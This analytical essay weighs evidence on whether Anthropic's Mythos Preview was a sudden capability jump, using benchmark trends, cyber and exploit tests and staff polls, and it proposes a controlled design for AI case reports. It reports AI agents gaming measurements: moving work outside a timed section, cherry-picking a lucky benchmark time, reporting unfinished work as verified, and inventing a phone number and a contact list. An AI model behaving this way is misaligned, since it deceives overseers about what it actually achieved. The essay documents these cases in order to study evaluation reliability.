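The AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, measures general capability using about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. A line through Anthropic's best models up to Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line. At that rate, 5.8 points is about five months of progress (5.8 / 13.6 ≈ 0.43 years).

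Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the announcement and scored only 1.0 point above the line. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic ranked Opus 4.7 below Mythos Preview. If the company had not disclosed Mythos Preview, its chart for April would have shown no sudden gain.

Anthropic also published slope ratios of 1.86 with the break at Opus 4.5 and 4.28 with the break at Opus 4.6. The earlier rate is nearly the same, at 15.5 and 15.7 points a year, but the later rate rises from 28.8 to 67.4. With the break at Opus 4.6, the later rate depends on just two models released two months apart, so the 4.28 largely reflects one high score.

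That score is uncertain because most of the benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview. Anthropic estimates the error by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. This measures how much the score depends on individual benchmarks, but not whether the whole collection favours Claude. Anthropic names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty.

AECI scores aren't comparable with public ECI scores either. *How good is Mythos?*, a sceptical May 2026 analysis on the blog Point Estimate, tried to place Mythos Preview on the public scale, whose trend includes every developer's models.

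| How the analysis estimated the public score | Score | Months ahead of trend | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks that Epoch AI uses and Anthropic reported | 160.35 | 1 | −1 to 3.7 |
| The same, with SWE-Bench Pro replacing SWE-bench Verified and some additions | 161.5 | 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 |
| Conversion from the AECI | 161 | 1.6 | −1 to 4 |

Much of the difference between 1.6 months and Anthropic's five months may come from the choice of trend line. If the industry's trend rises by 14 points a year and Mythos Preview was 1.6 months ahead of it, then Opus 4.6, with a public score of 155.2, had been about 1.4 months behind. Anthropic's models would then have gained three months on the rest of the industry, partly by catching up. The other two months could come from Anthropic's internal benchmarks or from measurement error.

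*How good is Mythos?* also objects to the date used for Mythos Preview. The trend dates other models from the day the public could first use them, but it dates Mythos Preview from its announcement. Anthropic's first public model of this class was Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to the public that day, the model would have been about 3.5 points above the company's earlier trend line, or three months ahead of it.

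The lead varies widely between benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, Mythos Preview scored 93.9% and was ten months ahead of trend. But at least 82 of that benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty, so the score must include passes on more than 50 of them. Mythos Preview was about three months ahead on SWE-Bench Pro and about one month ahead on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 82.7%, slightly higher than Mythos Preview's 82%.

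METR's time horizon measurement doesn't settle the question, because METR could only set a lower bound of 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February, and with a doubling time of 131 days, the trend would have reached about 16.5 hours by early April. A horizon of 16 hours would therefore be on trend, but the actual horizon may have been longer.

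A comparison between two models can also change when somebody corrects the test. One of Anthropic's tests measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. In June, Anthropic found that earlier runs had used different types of processor, which affected the times. In the earlier results it listed, Mythos Preview's speedup was 41% larger than Opus 4.6's. When Anthropic repeated the test on one type of processor, the speedup was 98% larger. Anthropic also excluded runs in which Mythos Preview had cheated by moving the work outside the timed part of the program, a method Anthropic hadn't seen before.

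### A step or a new slope?

Mythos 5, the next model in the series, came out on 9 June, 63 days after Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 gives it an AECI score of 161.3, compared with 158.9 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic concludes that progress had returned to its old rate from a higher starting point, as it would after a one-off step. The score expected after 63 days depends on the rate of progress assumed after Mythos Preview.

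| What happened at Mythos Preview | Points a year afterwards | Predicted score for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One-off step, then the old rate | 13.6 | 161.3 |
| New slope, break at Opus 4.5 | 28.8 | 163.9 |
| New slope, break at Opus 4.6 | 67.4 | 170.5 |

The actual score matches the prediction for a step almost exactly and makes the steepest slope very unlikely. But the 95% interval for Mythos 5, 157.3 to 165.4, also includes the prediction for the gentler new slope. If the errors in the two models' scores were independent, the gain between them could be anywhere from −2.9 to 7.6 points. The errors probably partly cancel, because the scores share many benchmarks. Even so, Anthropic's description of the result as "inconsistent with" compounding acceleration is too strong for two months of data.

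METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and said the results were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. This conclusion has limited support, because the tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on the model's ability and Anthropic supplied some of the evidence METR relied on.

Anthropic's cheaper models also stayed on the old trend line for a while after Mythos Preview rose above it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in late May, compares three models on a reduced set of 11 evaluations. Opus 4.7 scored 154.1, Opus 4.8 scored 155.5 and Mythos Preview scored 158.3. Opus had gained 1.4 points in six weeks, close to the 1.6 that the old rate predicts.

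The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, attributes the lead to Mythos Preview's larger size. A company can move to a larger class of model only occasionally, so this would explain a one-off step. It fits less well with Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July. According to thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, the model costs half as much as Fable 5 but equals or beats Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on many evaluations. The lower price suggests that Opus 5 is smaller than Fable 5, though price is only a rough guide to size. If Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 overall, the Opus models had gained roughly five points in two months, when the old trend predicts about two. This looks like a second gain above trend, although "many evaluations" isn't an AECI score.

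The evidence available by June best supported a one-time jump in capability. METR's November assessment, which included newer internal models, makes a lasting change in the rate of progress more plausible but doesn't settle the question.

### Why the gain in exploit development was hard to see

*How good is Mythos?* pooled the cyber tests available in early May and estimated that Mythos Preview was about three weeks ahead of trend, with a 90th percentile of 2.6 months. It put GPT-5.5 slightly further ahead. Five weeks later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

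Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, using a method similar to the ECI's. Most of them test exploit development. The straight trend line starts in early 2025, so it rests on little more than a year of data, which helps explain the wide interval.

The disagreement arose partly because people had tested different versions of the model. Some evaluators had used an early checkpoint, saved before training was complete, whose cyber scores were close to GPT-5.5's. Partners received a much stronger version in April. The sceptical estimate probably relied heavily on the early version. For example, it includes the claim that no model had completed the harder of two simulated networks built by the UK AI Security Institute, which the April version later completed in 3 of 10 attempts.

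Saturated tests hid the rest of the difference. On CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce known vulnerabilities, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. The sceptical analysis presented this near-tie as its strongest evidence against a large jump. Epoch AI regards the benchmark as essentially saturated, because some of its tasks are too poorly specified for any model to solve reliably. Two newer benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, were less saturated and showed a large gap.

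Anthropic published scores for three of its models on several cyber tests, all with safeguards switched off. ExploitBench scores run from 0 to 16. In the Firefox test, a model tries to develop exploits for flaws that the browser's developers have since fixed.

| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 73.1% | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| ExploitBench | 3.66 | 5.45 | 9.90 |
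| Firefox, at least partial success | 35.2% | 68.8% | 86.8% |
| Firefox, full success | 1.2% | 8.8% | 70.8% |

On CyberGym, Mythos Preview looks like another ordinary improvement. On ExploitBench, its lead over Opus 4.8 is more than twice the difference between the two Opus models. The two Firefox rows come from the same runs, but Mythos Preview leads Opus 4.8 by 18 points when partial success counts and by 62 when it doesn't. Opus 4.8 was already making partial progress on most attempts, but someone who saw only the last row would think the ability had appeared almost from nothing.

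The 250 trials in the Firefox test also provide less evidence than 250 independent trials would, because almost every successful run in Anthropic's original test relied on the same two flaws. Mythos Preview still led when Anthropic repeated the test without those flaws.

Calling Mythos Preview the first model to complete the 32-step attack on the institute's easier simulated network similarly makes a modest advance sound like a new ability. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, but the best attempt by Opus 4.6 had already reached step 28, and GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10.

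GPT-5.5 costs a quarter to a fifth as much per token as Mythos Preview, so it would do better in a comparison at equal cost, and might even have beaten the early version of Mythos Preview. But the gap on the new benchmarks is large, and the tasks are fixed and have results from earlier models. It is reasonable to call the gain in exploit development sudden, though it could amount to anything from a few months of progress to a year.

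### Why discovery remains unresolved

Partners in Project Glasswing reported many more vulnerabilities after they received the model. Epoch AI counted high and critical vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations and found that the total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Public records lag behind discovery, so later counts for the same months may be higher.

At the same time, the amount of searching rose sharply. Anthropic offered partners up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. An increase of 262% means 3.62 times as many vulnerabilities. If the number found is the amount of searching multiplied by the number found per search, the following changes would produce the same count:

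| Amount of searching | Vulnerabilities found per search | Total compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 3.62 times | Unchanged | 3.62 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.9 times | 3.62 times |
| Unchanged | 3.62 times | 3.62 times |

Only the last two involve a better model. Extra searching has diminishing returns, so spending alone would have to rise by a factor of more than 3.62 to explain the increase. That is possible, since the partners were offered $100 million in credits. The published figures don't include the partners' earlier spending or how many of the credits they had used by May.

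Fewer false alarms could also raise the count of confirmed vulnerabilities. Suppose a security team can check 100 reports a month. It would confirm 20 vulnerabilities with a model whose reports are right 20% of the time and 60 with a model whose reports are right 60% of the time, even if both models had noticed the same flaws. Epoch AI thinks much of Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery comes from having fewer false alarms, because a model that can build a working exploit can check whether a suspected flaw is real. This is valuable to the security team, but it is a different improvement from noticing flaws that older models missed.

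The partners' reports are mostly favourable. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Amazon's cloud division said it was better than earlier models. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported completing a year's worth of testing in under three weeks, but credited frontier models in general, including OpenAI's. As Epoch AI summarises them, none of these reports compares an old and a new model on the same code with the same budget.

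By contrast, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in curl, a widely used code library, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was better at finding issues than earlier tools.

However, curl is one of the most heavily checked code bases in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. The flaws those tools could find had been fixed, much as the easier Erdős problems had been solved before anyone tested Astra on the rest. One new finding could mean that Mythos Preview is little better than earlier tools, or that curl had few serious flaws left. The result does suggest that earlier tools were already good at finding flaws, at least in this code.

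The start-up AISLE supports that view, claiming that even small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw that someone has already found may be much easier than searching a whole code base for it, so the claim is weak evidence of how many new flaws those models would find.

Anthropic's internal test OSS-Fuzz is the closest thing to a direct comparison. Models start from about 830 points in open-source software, with no clues about where the flaws are. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview earned at least the lowest passing grade on 76.7% of these starting points and Opus 4.8 on 38.5%. That grade requires causing a crash but not building an exploit, so it comes close to measuring discovery.

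This is evidence that Mythos Preview finds more, and it makes the most sceptical position hard to defend. But outsiders can't inspect the test. Opus 4.7 did about as well as Opus 4.8, and Anthropic gives no scores for older models, so there is no trend line. Without one, evaluators can conclude that Mythos Preview was better at discovery in spring 2026, but not that the improvement was faster than before.

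### What Anthropic's staff observed

Anthropic asked 18 employees about Mythos Preview's strengths and limitations. One thought it could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on its scaffold. If the 18 had been a random sample, one in 18 would be compatible with between 0.1% and 27% of all such employees thinking it could already do so. When Anthropic discussed the answers with respondents for the previous model, the numbers fell. It suspects they would have fallen this time too, but it did not hold that discussion.

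In a separate opt-in poll on the company's chat system, 130 staff estimated how much more productive the model made them. The geometric mean of their estimates was about 4, meaning four times as much output as with no AI. Respondents chose from a list of values, and the question included an example of 1.25 that might have influenced them. Anthropic warns against treating such quick estimates as reliable.

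Even a perfect answer to that question wouldn't measure a sudden gain, because the question compares Mythos Preview with no AI. If the same staff would have answered 3 for Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview raised their output by a third, and if they would have answered 1.5, it raised their output by much more.

One external test offers a better comparison. Researchers gave Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 an unpublished machine-learning task with five main insights to rediscover. Mythos Preview found four and Opus 4.6 found two. The researchers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find those four. They called Mythos Preview a significant step up but found it overconfident and a poor judge of its own ideas. The task was unusually easy to verify, and two extra insights on one task are too few to show how large the improvement was.

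Anthropic published several of the model's failures to explain why it couldn't replace the company's researchers. In one session, the user found four factual errors in a tutorial the model had written, even after asking twice for the facts to be checked. In another, the model gave a correct answer about how Anthropic's software behaves, then confidently reversed it. It ran a simple test only when the user asked, and the test showed that the reversal was wrong.

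The most relevant failure concerns measurement. In a task to make a program faster, Mythos Preview finished improving the code and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code, in search of a lucky time. The typical time was about 7.58 microseconds, but the model recorded one result of 7.473 microseconds as a new best. Its notes show that it had identified the improvement as luck.

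Anthropic describes that result as about two standard deviations faster than usual. If the times follow a normal distribution, 160 runs of an unchanged program have about a 97% chance of producing at least one result that fast. The model selected its best attempt, and the same kind of selection distorts case reports. A reader who saw only the model's final figure would have believed there was a 1.4% improvement when there was none.

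These examples show that such failures happen, but not how often, because Anthropic chose them from internal reports of problems. In 886 everyday uses of Mythos 5, Anthropic found 41 cases in which the model stated an unverified guess as fact and 16 in which it reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. There are no matching counts for Mythos Preview, so these figures can't show whether the newer model is more reliable.

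### What can a measured acceleration say about its cause?

Anthropic tracks the speed of progress partly to find out whether AI is speeding up AI development. Its safety policy sets the threshold for concern at roughly two years of progress in one year because of AI. Anthropic considers measurements of the speed of progress able to rule this out but not to prove it.

If AI had doubled the pace of progress, scores should be rising faster than before. If they aren't, AI probably hasn't sped up progress that much. But scores can also rise faster because the company hired more researchers, bought more computing power or had a good idea, so a faster rise doesn't show that AI caused it.

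The reasoning in the first direction further requires that nothing else slowed progress at the same time, because a shortage of computing power could hide a contribution from AI. The measurement must also be precise enough to detect a doubling, and the AECI results for Mythos 5 alone are not. Twice the old rate would have produced a gain of 4.7 points since Mythos Preview, and the interval around the measured gain of 2.4 points is too wide to exclude that.

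For Mythos Preview, the index did show an acceleration, so Anthropic had to argue about the cause directly. Its main evidence is interviews with the people behind the advances, who said that AI models had given them no significant help. Anthropic admits that this is the evidence it can least support in public, because the details are commercially sensitive, but it gave external reviewers more information. The interviews are probably informative, though researchers may not be the best judges of how much a tool contributed to their own success.

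Anthropic also followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. It found that the contributions were real but smaller than first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. Anthropic notes that it checked only positive claims, so it could have missed contributions nobody had noticed.

Anthropic and Ryan Greenblatt disagree more sharply about what the productivity poll implies for the pace of overall progress. A researcher who produces four times as much doesn't make the company progress four times as fast, because promising ideas still have to wait for computing power to test them at scale. Anthropic estimates that doubling the pace of overall progress would take about 40 times the output without AI, roughly ten times the reported increase. Greenblatt thinks a fourfold increase in productivity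 would already speed up progress by about 1.75 times.

Their assumptions are easier to compare in a simple model. If productivity rises by a factor of u, progress speeds up by a factor of u^e, where the exponent e measures how strongly progress depends on researchers' output.

| | Exponent e | Effect of 4 times the productivity | Productivity needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's estimate | 0.19 | 1.3 times | 40 times |
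| Greenblatt's estimate | 0.40 | 1.75 times | 5.6 times |

Mythos Preview was already near the threshold by Greenblatt's estimate but far from it by Anthropic's. Resolving this disagreement would take evidence about how much faster research goes when researchers produce more but have the same computing power. A better poll wouldn't resolve it, since both estimates start from the same answer of 4.

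Mythos Preview couldn't have caused the jump in its own score. Anthropic's staff first got wide access to an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, so any help it gave would show up mainly in later models. METR's November estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 2 concerns that later period, so it isn't evidence of what caused the gain in April.

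## How should a case report be run so that it can measure change?

The evidence for a sudden gain in Mythos Preview was strongest in exploit development, where older models had attempted the same tasks under the same rules. Few case reports include such a comparison, but anyone who runs a large project can plan one. Kapoor and colleagues' guidance for open-world evaluations is a starting point.

### What makes an evaluation open-world

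Kapoor and colleagues classify evaluations along five dimensions:

- openness, meaning that the agent deals with live users, services or platforms
- complexity and duration, meaning that the task would take a person days or weeks
- the number of tasks, which is small enough for people to inspect each one closely
- human intervention, which means that people may help with obstacles unrelated to the capability under test
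- the method of evaluation, which is mainly reading the agent's logs

No single dimension determines whether an evaluation is open-world. The C compiler project counts as open-world even though its agents worked in a sealed environment, because it was one long task that a person supervised and assessed in words.

Open-world evaluations are unusual in letting people help the agent. Many websites use CAPTCHAs, small puzzles meant to keep programs out. An agent that gets stuck on one fails a benchmark task, even if it could have done everything else. In an open-world evaluation, a person can solve the puzzle so that the agent can continue.

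Kapoor and colleagues list the drawbacks of this freedom. It is hard to separate the agent's work from the helper's. Two groups that run nominally the same evaluation may get results that can't be compared. Logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so reviewers may miss important events. The internet also changes, so an agent may find a solution online next year that wasn't there this year. In the essay version, Kapoor and colleagues conclude that these evaluations are "not useful for comparing the accuracy of different models or agents".

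### An app for $1,000

Their project for running such evaluations is CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). In its first experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The team was less interested in the programming than in the publishing process, which included security certificates, a privacy policy, compliance forms and Apple's review.

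The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in the OpenClaw scaffold, with its own Mac, email account and developer account. Setting this up took about eight hours of human work and $50. The team told the agent that it was being tested and that unnecessary requests for help would count against it. The real run followed two dry runs that stopped before submission.

The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, completed the forms and submitted everything in about 45 minutes, for $25. Apple approved the app ten days later. The whole run cost about $1,000, nearly all of it spent on checking whether Apple had replied. The team had set the agent to check every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's usual 30.

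People intervened five times. They restarted OpenClaw after a crash, logged in to the developer account, confirmed a security prompt that Apple doesn't let software click, and approved the release. The fifth was avoidable. The agent asked for help because it couldn't find login details it already had, then found a stored access key and continued without logging in.

A report on the outcome alone would have included only the fact that the app was published. The logs also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's review form instead of asking for one, which the team discovered only in a later check. Partway through the wait, the agent also began, without being told to, handing the status checks to smaller helper agents and keeping shorter notes. This cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of checking would have cost $8,400.

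Apple's approval was a weak test of quality. The app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its App Store screenshot has obvious formatting errors. Because Apple raised no objections, the experiment also couldn't show how the agent would handle a rejection.

### Six recommendations

Kapoor and colleagues drew six recommendations from this experiment and from earlier case reports.

| Recommendation | Fault it corrects |
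|---|---|
| State which capability the run measures and what a success would imply | Some readers judged the C compiler as a test of long autonomous work, others as a product |
| Record when, why and how people step in | A headline can credit the agent with human work |
| Analyse the logs and publish them | The outcome hides shortcuts and invented data, and outsiders can't check the analysis |
| Monitor the agent during the run | People notice harmful actions only afterwards |
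| Do dry runs first | Faults in the scaffold or the success criteria spoil the main run |
| Report the cost | Readers can't judge whether a larger budget would have achieved more |

A report that follows these rules is much easier to interpret. Readers of the app experiment know what the agent did, what people did and what each part cost. But they can't tell whether Opus 4.5 would also have succeeded, because nobody tested it on the same task, and better documentation can't make up for that missing comparison.

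### Turning a report into a comparison

The evaluator should announce the task, the success criterion and the number of runs before the first run starts. Otherwise the evaluator can too easily settle on whichever task the new model happened to complete. Choosing the task at random is safer still, for example by listing fifty suitable software projects and drawing one. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) does something similar in mathematics by testing models on a random sample of conjectures.

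Every run should have the same budget. Prices change, so $20,000 may buy several times as many tokens from one model as from another. Fixing the dollar amount measures what a customer can get for that price, while fixing the number of tokens comes closer to measuring the model alone. The report should give both the dollar amount and the number of tokens.

A team has to publish every attempt, including dry runs. If it repairs its scaffold after each failed dry run until the new model succeeds, the main run is the last of several attempts, and the scaffold now suits the new model. The team can avoid this by doing its dry runs on a different task, or by giving both models the same number of dry runs.

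The older model should then attempt the same task in the same scaffold. That scaffold may suit one model better, which would make the comparison unfair. Gusev and Bernal Neira, for example, found that tools built for earlier models held newer ones back. If the budget allows, the evaluator can run each model in both the old and the new scaffold. This doubles the number of runs but shows how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the scaffold.

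People outside the project should grade the results without knowing which model produced them. The person who answers the agents' requests for help shouldn't know either, because a helper who expects the new model to succeed may give it better hints.

Benchmarks of large projects, such as MirrorCode and FrontierMath Erdős, meet several of these conditions, but only for work that a program can check. Shadow evaluations use expert graders but so far haven't included an older model for comparison.

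### How many runs?

When the new model succeeds in every run and the old one fails in every run, Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split this complete if the two models were equally good.

Suppose the new model succeeds in all three of its runs and the old model fails in all three. If the choice of model made no difference, any three of the six runs would be equally likely to be the successful ones. There are 20 ways to choose three runs from six, and in two of them one model has all the successes, so p = 2/20, or 0.10. For the same kind of result with n runs per model, p is 2 divided by the number of ways to choose n runs from 2n.

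| Runs of each model | Ways to place the successes | p | Cost at $20,000 per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 | $120,000 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.03 | $160,000 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 | $200,000 |

A comparison needs at least four runs of each model to reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and with only four, every run of the new model must succeed and every run of the old one must fail. Five runs each allow one exception, since four successes against none gives p = 0.048. If the new model really succeeds 80% of the time and the old one never does, the chance of reaching the threshold is 41% with four runs each and 74% with five. That increase is well worth the additional $40,000 for the fifth pair of runs.

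Smaller gains are much more expensive to detect. If the success rate rises from 10% to 50%, an evaluator needs about 25 runs of each model for an 80% chance of a significant result, which would cost $1 million. This design is therefore practical only for very large gains, but the gains claimed in dramatic case reports are usually that large.

The test also applies only to the task that was run. In METR's data, repeated runs by the same agent on the same task usually all succeed or all fail, so five runs of each model may add little to what the first pair showed. Spending the money on more tasks can be better. If each model attempts six different projects once, and the new model completes all six while the old one completes none, p is 2 × (1/2)^6, or 0.03. The 12 runs cost $240,000, and the result covers six projects instead of one.

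An evaluator can show a gain with two models, but needs at least a third to show that the gain was sudden, because that depends on how fast earlier models were improving. The evaluator also needs to set intermediate goals in advance, in case both older models fail every time. If the task is to write a compiler, these goals could be passing a test suite, building a large program and building Linux. Running each of the three models five times would cost $300,000, not counting the graders.

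### First Proof

*First Proof* (2026) goes a long way towards this design. In February, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions from their own unpublished research and put encrypted answers online. Anyone could try the questions for about a week before the answers came out. The organisers didn't call this a benchmark because it had only ten questions and no grading scheme.

OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) shows how loosely controlled a test can be when a participant runs it. The company tried all ten questions with an internal model and first thought that six of the proofs were probably correct, but later lowered that number to five. People picked the best of a few attempts for some questions, and sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising earlier. OpenAI acknowledged that the process was less clean than a controlled evaluation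 should be.

An OpenAI researcher said the model, which was still in training, got better "day by day". It first solved questions 9 and 10, later question 6, and two days after that question 4. This resembles a comparison between an old model and a new one, since versions of one model attempted the same questions. But OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts each version made, and hints from earlier attempts may have helped the later ones. With more attempts or hints, even a model that had stopped improving could solve more questions.

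According to The FAS Current, the organisers found some submitted solutions nearly impossible to check, and sometimes couldn't tell how much the AI had done by itself. So they ran the second batch themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The organisers announced the test in March and ran it between 28 May and 1 June. Four systems each had 24 hours to answer ten new problems without human help. About 30 specialists graded the solutions under animal names that hid their origin, with two or three referees for each solution. The organisers published the solutions, referee reports, costs and logs.

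Nature called it the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. OpenAI and Anthropic donated money to the project, but the people who contributed problems agreed not to work for AI companies from March to September, which gives some protection against conflicts of interest.

A budget limit matters because the cost of using the same model can vary widely. In the published results, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro cost $117 for all ten problems when given a single prompt per problem. A scaffold from the University of California, Los Angeles, that used the same model cost $4,799, 41 times as much. Abouzaid and colleagues conclude that such scaffolds can improve the mathematics, but at a substantial price. If the single-prompt run had used last year's model and the scaffold this year's, a reader might have mistaken the effect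 of extra spending for progress in the model.

The grading rules also affected which systems passed. Three systems passed a problem about paper Möbius bands by closely following a published proof. One copied the proof's labels without citing it, which the referees said would probably get a human author rejected at once. It still passed because the rules put mathematical correctness first. A report that didn't state this rule could leave readers with a better impression of the system than the referees had.

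The second batch still has no older model for comparison. The organisers tried each problem beforehand on several models, including Opus 4.7 and versions of GPT-5.5, and none solved any of the final ten. But those trials had a 30-minute limit, and the organisers used them to screen out unsuitable problems, so their zero scores can't serve as a baseline. The first batch can't serve as one either, because the problems, participants and grading all changed.

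The organisers planned a third batch for August to October 2026. Adding GPT-5.5 Pro as an older model for comparison would cost little more than $100 in computing, but its ten solutions would need 20 to 30 more referee reports. A comparison on ten problems could detect only a large gain. To reach p < 0.05, the new model would have to solve at least six problems that the old one missed, and miss none that the old one solved.

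### AI Village

AI Village includes older models, which First Proof does not, but it is much less controlled. It gives each AI agent a computer and internet access, puts the agents in a shared group chat, and sets them open-ended goals such as raising money for charity. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* covers 16 goals and 19 models from April to December 2025. Anyone can watch the agents live or read their logs, so their failures are public too. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product for sale because it kept clicking in the wrong place.

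Old and new models worked on the same goals at the same time, in the same general scaffold. In a chess tournament, Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 matches and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet played eight. When the models built an online museum, Opus 4.5 made 18 exhibits and Sonnet made eight. Both results suggest that the newer model works about twice as fast.

But Tekofsky calls the project "an existence proof, not a controlled experiment". There was only one copy of each model, and each kept its memory from earlier goals. The agents also affected each other. OpenAI's o3 once invented a list of 93 contacts, and the other agents spent more than eight hours acting on it. The number of chess matches is weak evidence of chess ability, since the only wins by checkmate came from agents that had used a chess program.

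The team could easily turn one of these goals into an experiment. It could start five fresh copies of an old model and five of a new one, have each work alone, and ask outsiders to grade the results. It has already run a few goals with single agents, which typically did about as well as the whole group.

### How medicine treats single cases

Doctors have published reports of single patients for centuries. The CARE guideline, which Gagnier and colleagues published in 2013, is a 13-item checklist for writing them. Its items include a timeline, the treatment, the outcome, any harmful or unexpected events, and the patient's view. The guideline makes case reports more complete, much as the six recommendations for open-world evaluations do for AI. But doctors still rely on trials to find out whether most treatments work.

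Some treatments never needed a trial, though. In *When are randomised trials unnecessary?* (2007), Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues argued that an effect can be so large, compared with the normal variation in an illness, that bias can't plausibly explain it. They gave insulin for diabetes as one example, and suggested as a rough guide that bias alone is very unlikely to produce a tenfold difference in rates.

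A defender of case reports could argue that an AI-built compiler is like insulin, because everyone knows earlier models couldn't write one. This argument is sometimes good, for example when the problem is famous and many people had already given it to older models.

Before insulin, doctors had watched many children with diabetes die, so they knew what happened without treatment. Most large AI projects have no such record of older models' attempts. When people tried older models on the nonsofic group problem that Astra had solved, some of those models solved it too.

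The size of the effect also depends on what the experimenter counts as success. In the Firefox test described earlier, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.8 was much larger when only full success counted. A developer has much more room to choose the measure than a doctor who counts deaths, and can often find a threshold that the old model just misses and the new one just passes. The ratio between the two models' success rates can then be arbitrarily large.

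AI researchers can run comparisons more easily than doctors can. Withholding a promising treatment from patients for a comparison may be unethical, and no patient can repeat the same illness with a different treatment. Testing an old model on a task it may fail, such as writing a compiler, harms nobody, and each run can start from exactly the same files. The case for accepting evidence without a comparison is therefore weaker in AI than in medicine.

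### Cost, leaks and withdrawn models

A laboratory that spends $20,000 on a demonstration may not want to spend $200,000 on a measurement, and it doesn't have to if it only wants to warn people that something is now possible. But Epoch spent slightly more than $200,000 on its attempts at the Erdős problems, so an evaluation organisation can afford a measurement, and a large AI company can do so more easily.

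Many informative tasks also cost much less than the compiler. Ten runs of the app experiment up to submission would cost about $250, and a simple program could check for Apple's reply at almost no cost. But submitting the apps would make Apple's reviewers examine ten nearly identical ones, which is why Kapoor and colleagues stopped their dry runs before submission. A repeated experiment could stop there too and have outside graders judge the apps, but it would then no longer test the agent against a live platform.

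Changes in web content are a serious problem for comparing a new model's result with last year's result for the old one. The problem is small if the evaluator runs both models in the same week, alternating between them, because both then have access to nearly the same web content.

Leaks into training data, which usually favour the newer model, are harder to prevent. The First Proof organisers switched off data sharing when they tried out the first batch, but Google still kept their queries for three days and OpenAI for 30. In preliminary trials of the second batch, they used only services that keep no data, which excluded GPT-5.5 Pro from those trials because it wasn't available on those terms.

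Publishing the logs makes the task unusable for later models. To keep testing after publication, evaluators can prepare a set of similar tasks, keep most of them secret and publish one after each round. They then need to run the older model on each new task too.

Those runs are possible only while the older model is available, and developers regularly withdraw models. Kapoor and colleagues ask companies to give outside evaluators access to new models before release. Access to old models after withdrawal would be just as useful for measuring change. Anyone can download and keep the files of an open-weight model, so including the same one in every round would provide a fixed point of comparison.

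Without such access, evaluators can still run today's models on several secret tasks and save the results and the scaffold. When a new model appears, they can run it on the same tasks in the same scaffold, and graders can mark the old and new work together. It is best to fund the first runs before anyone has a breakthrough to announce.
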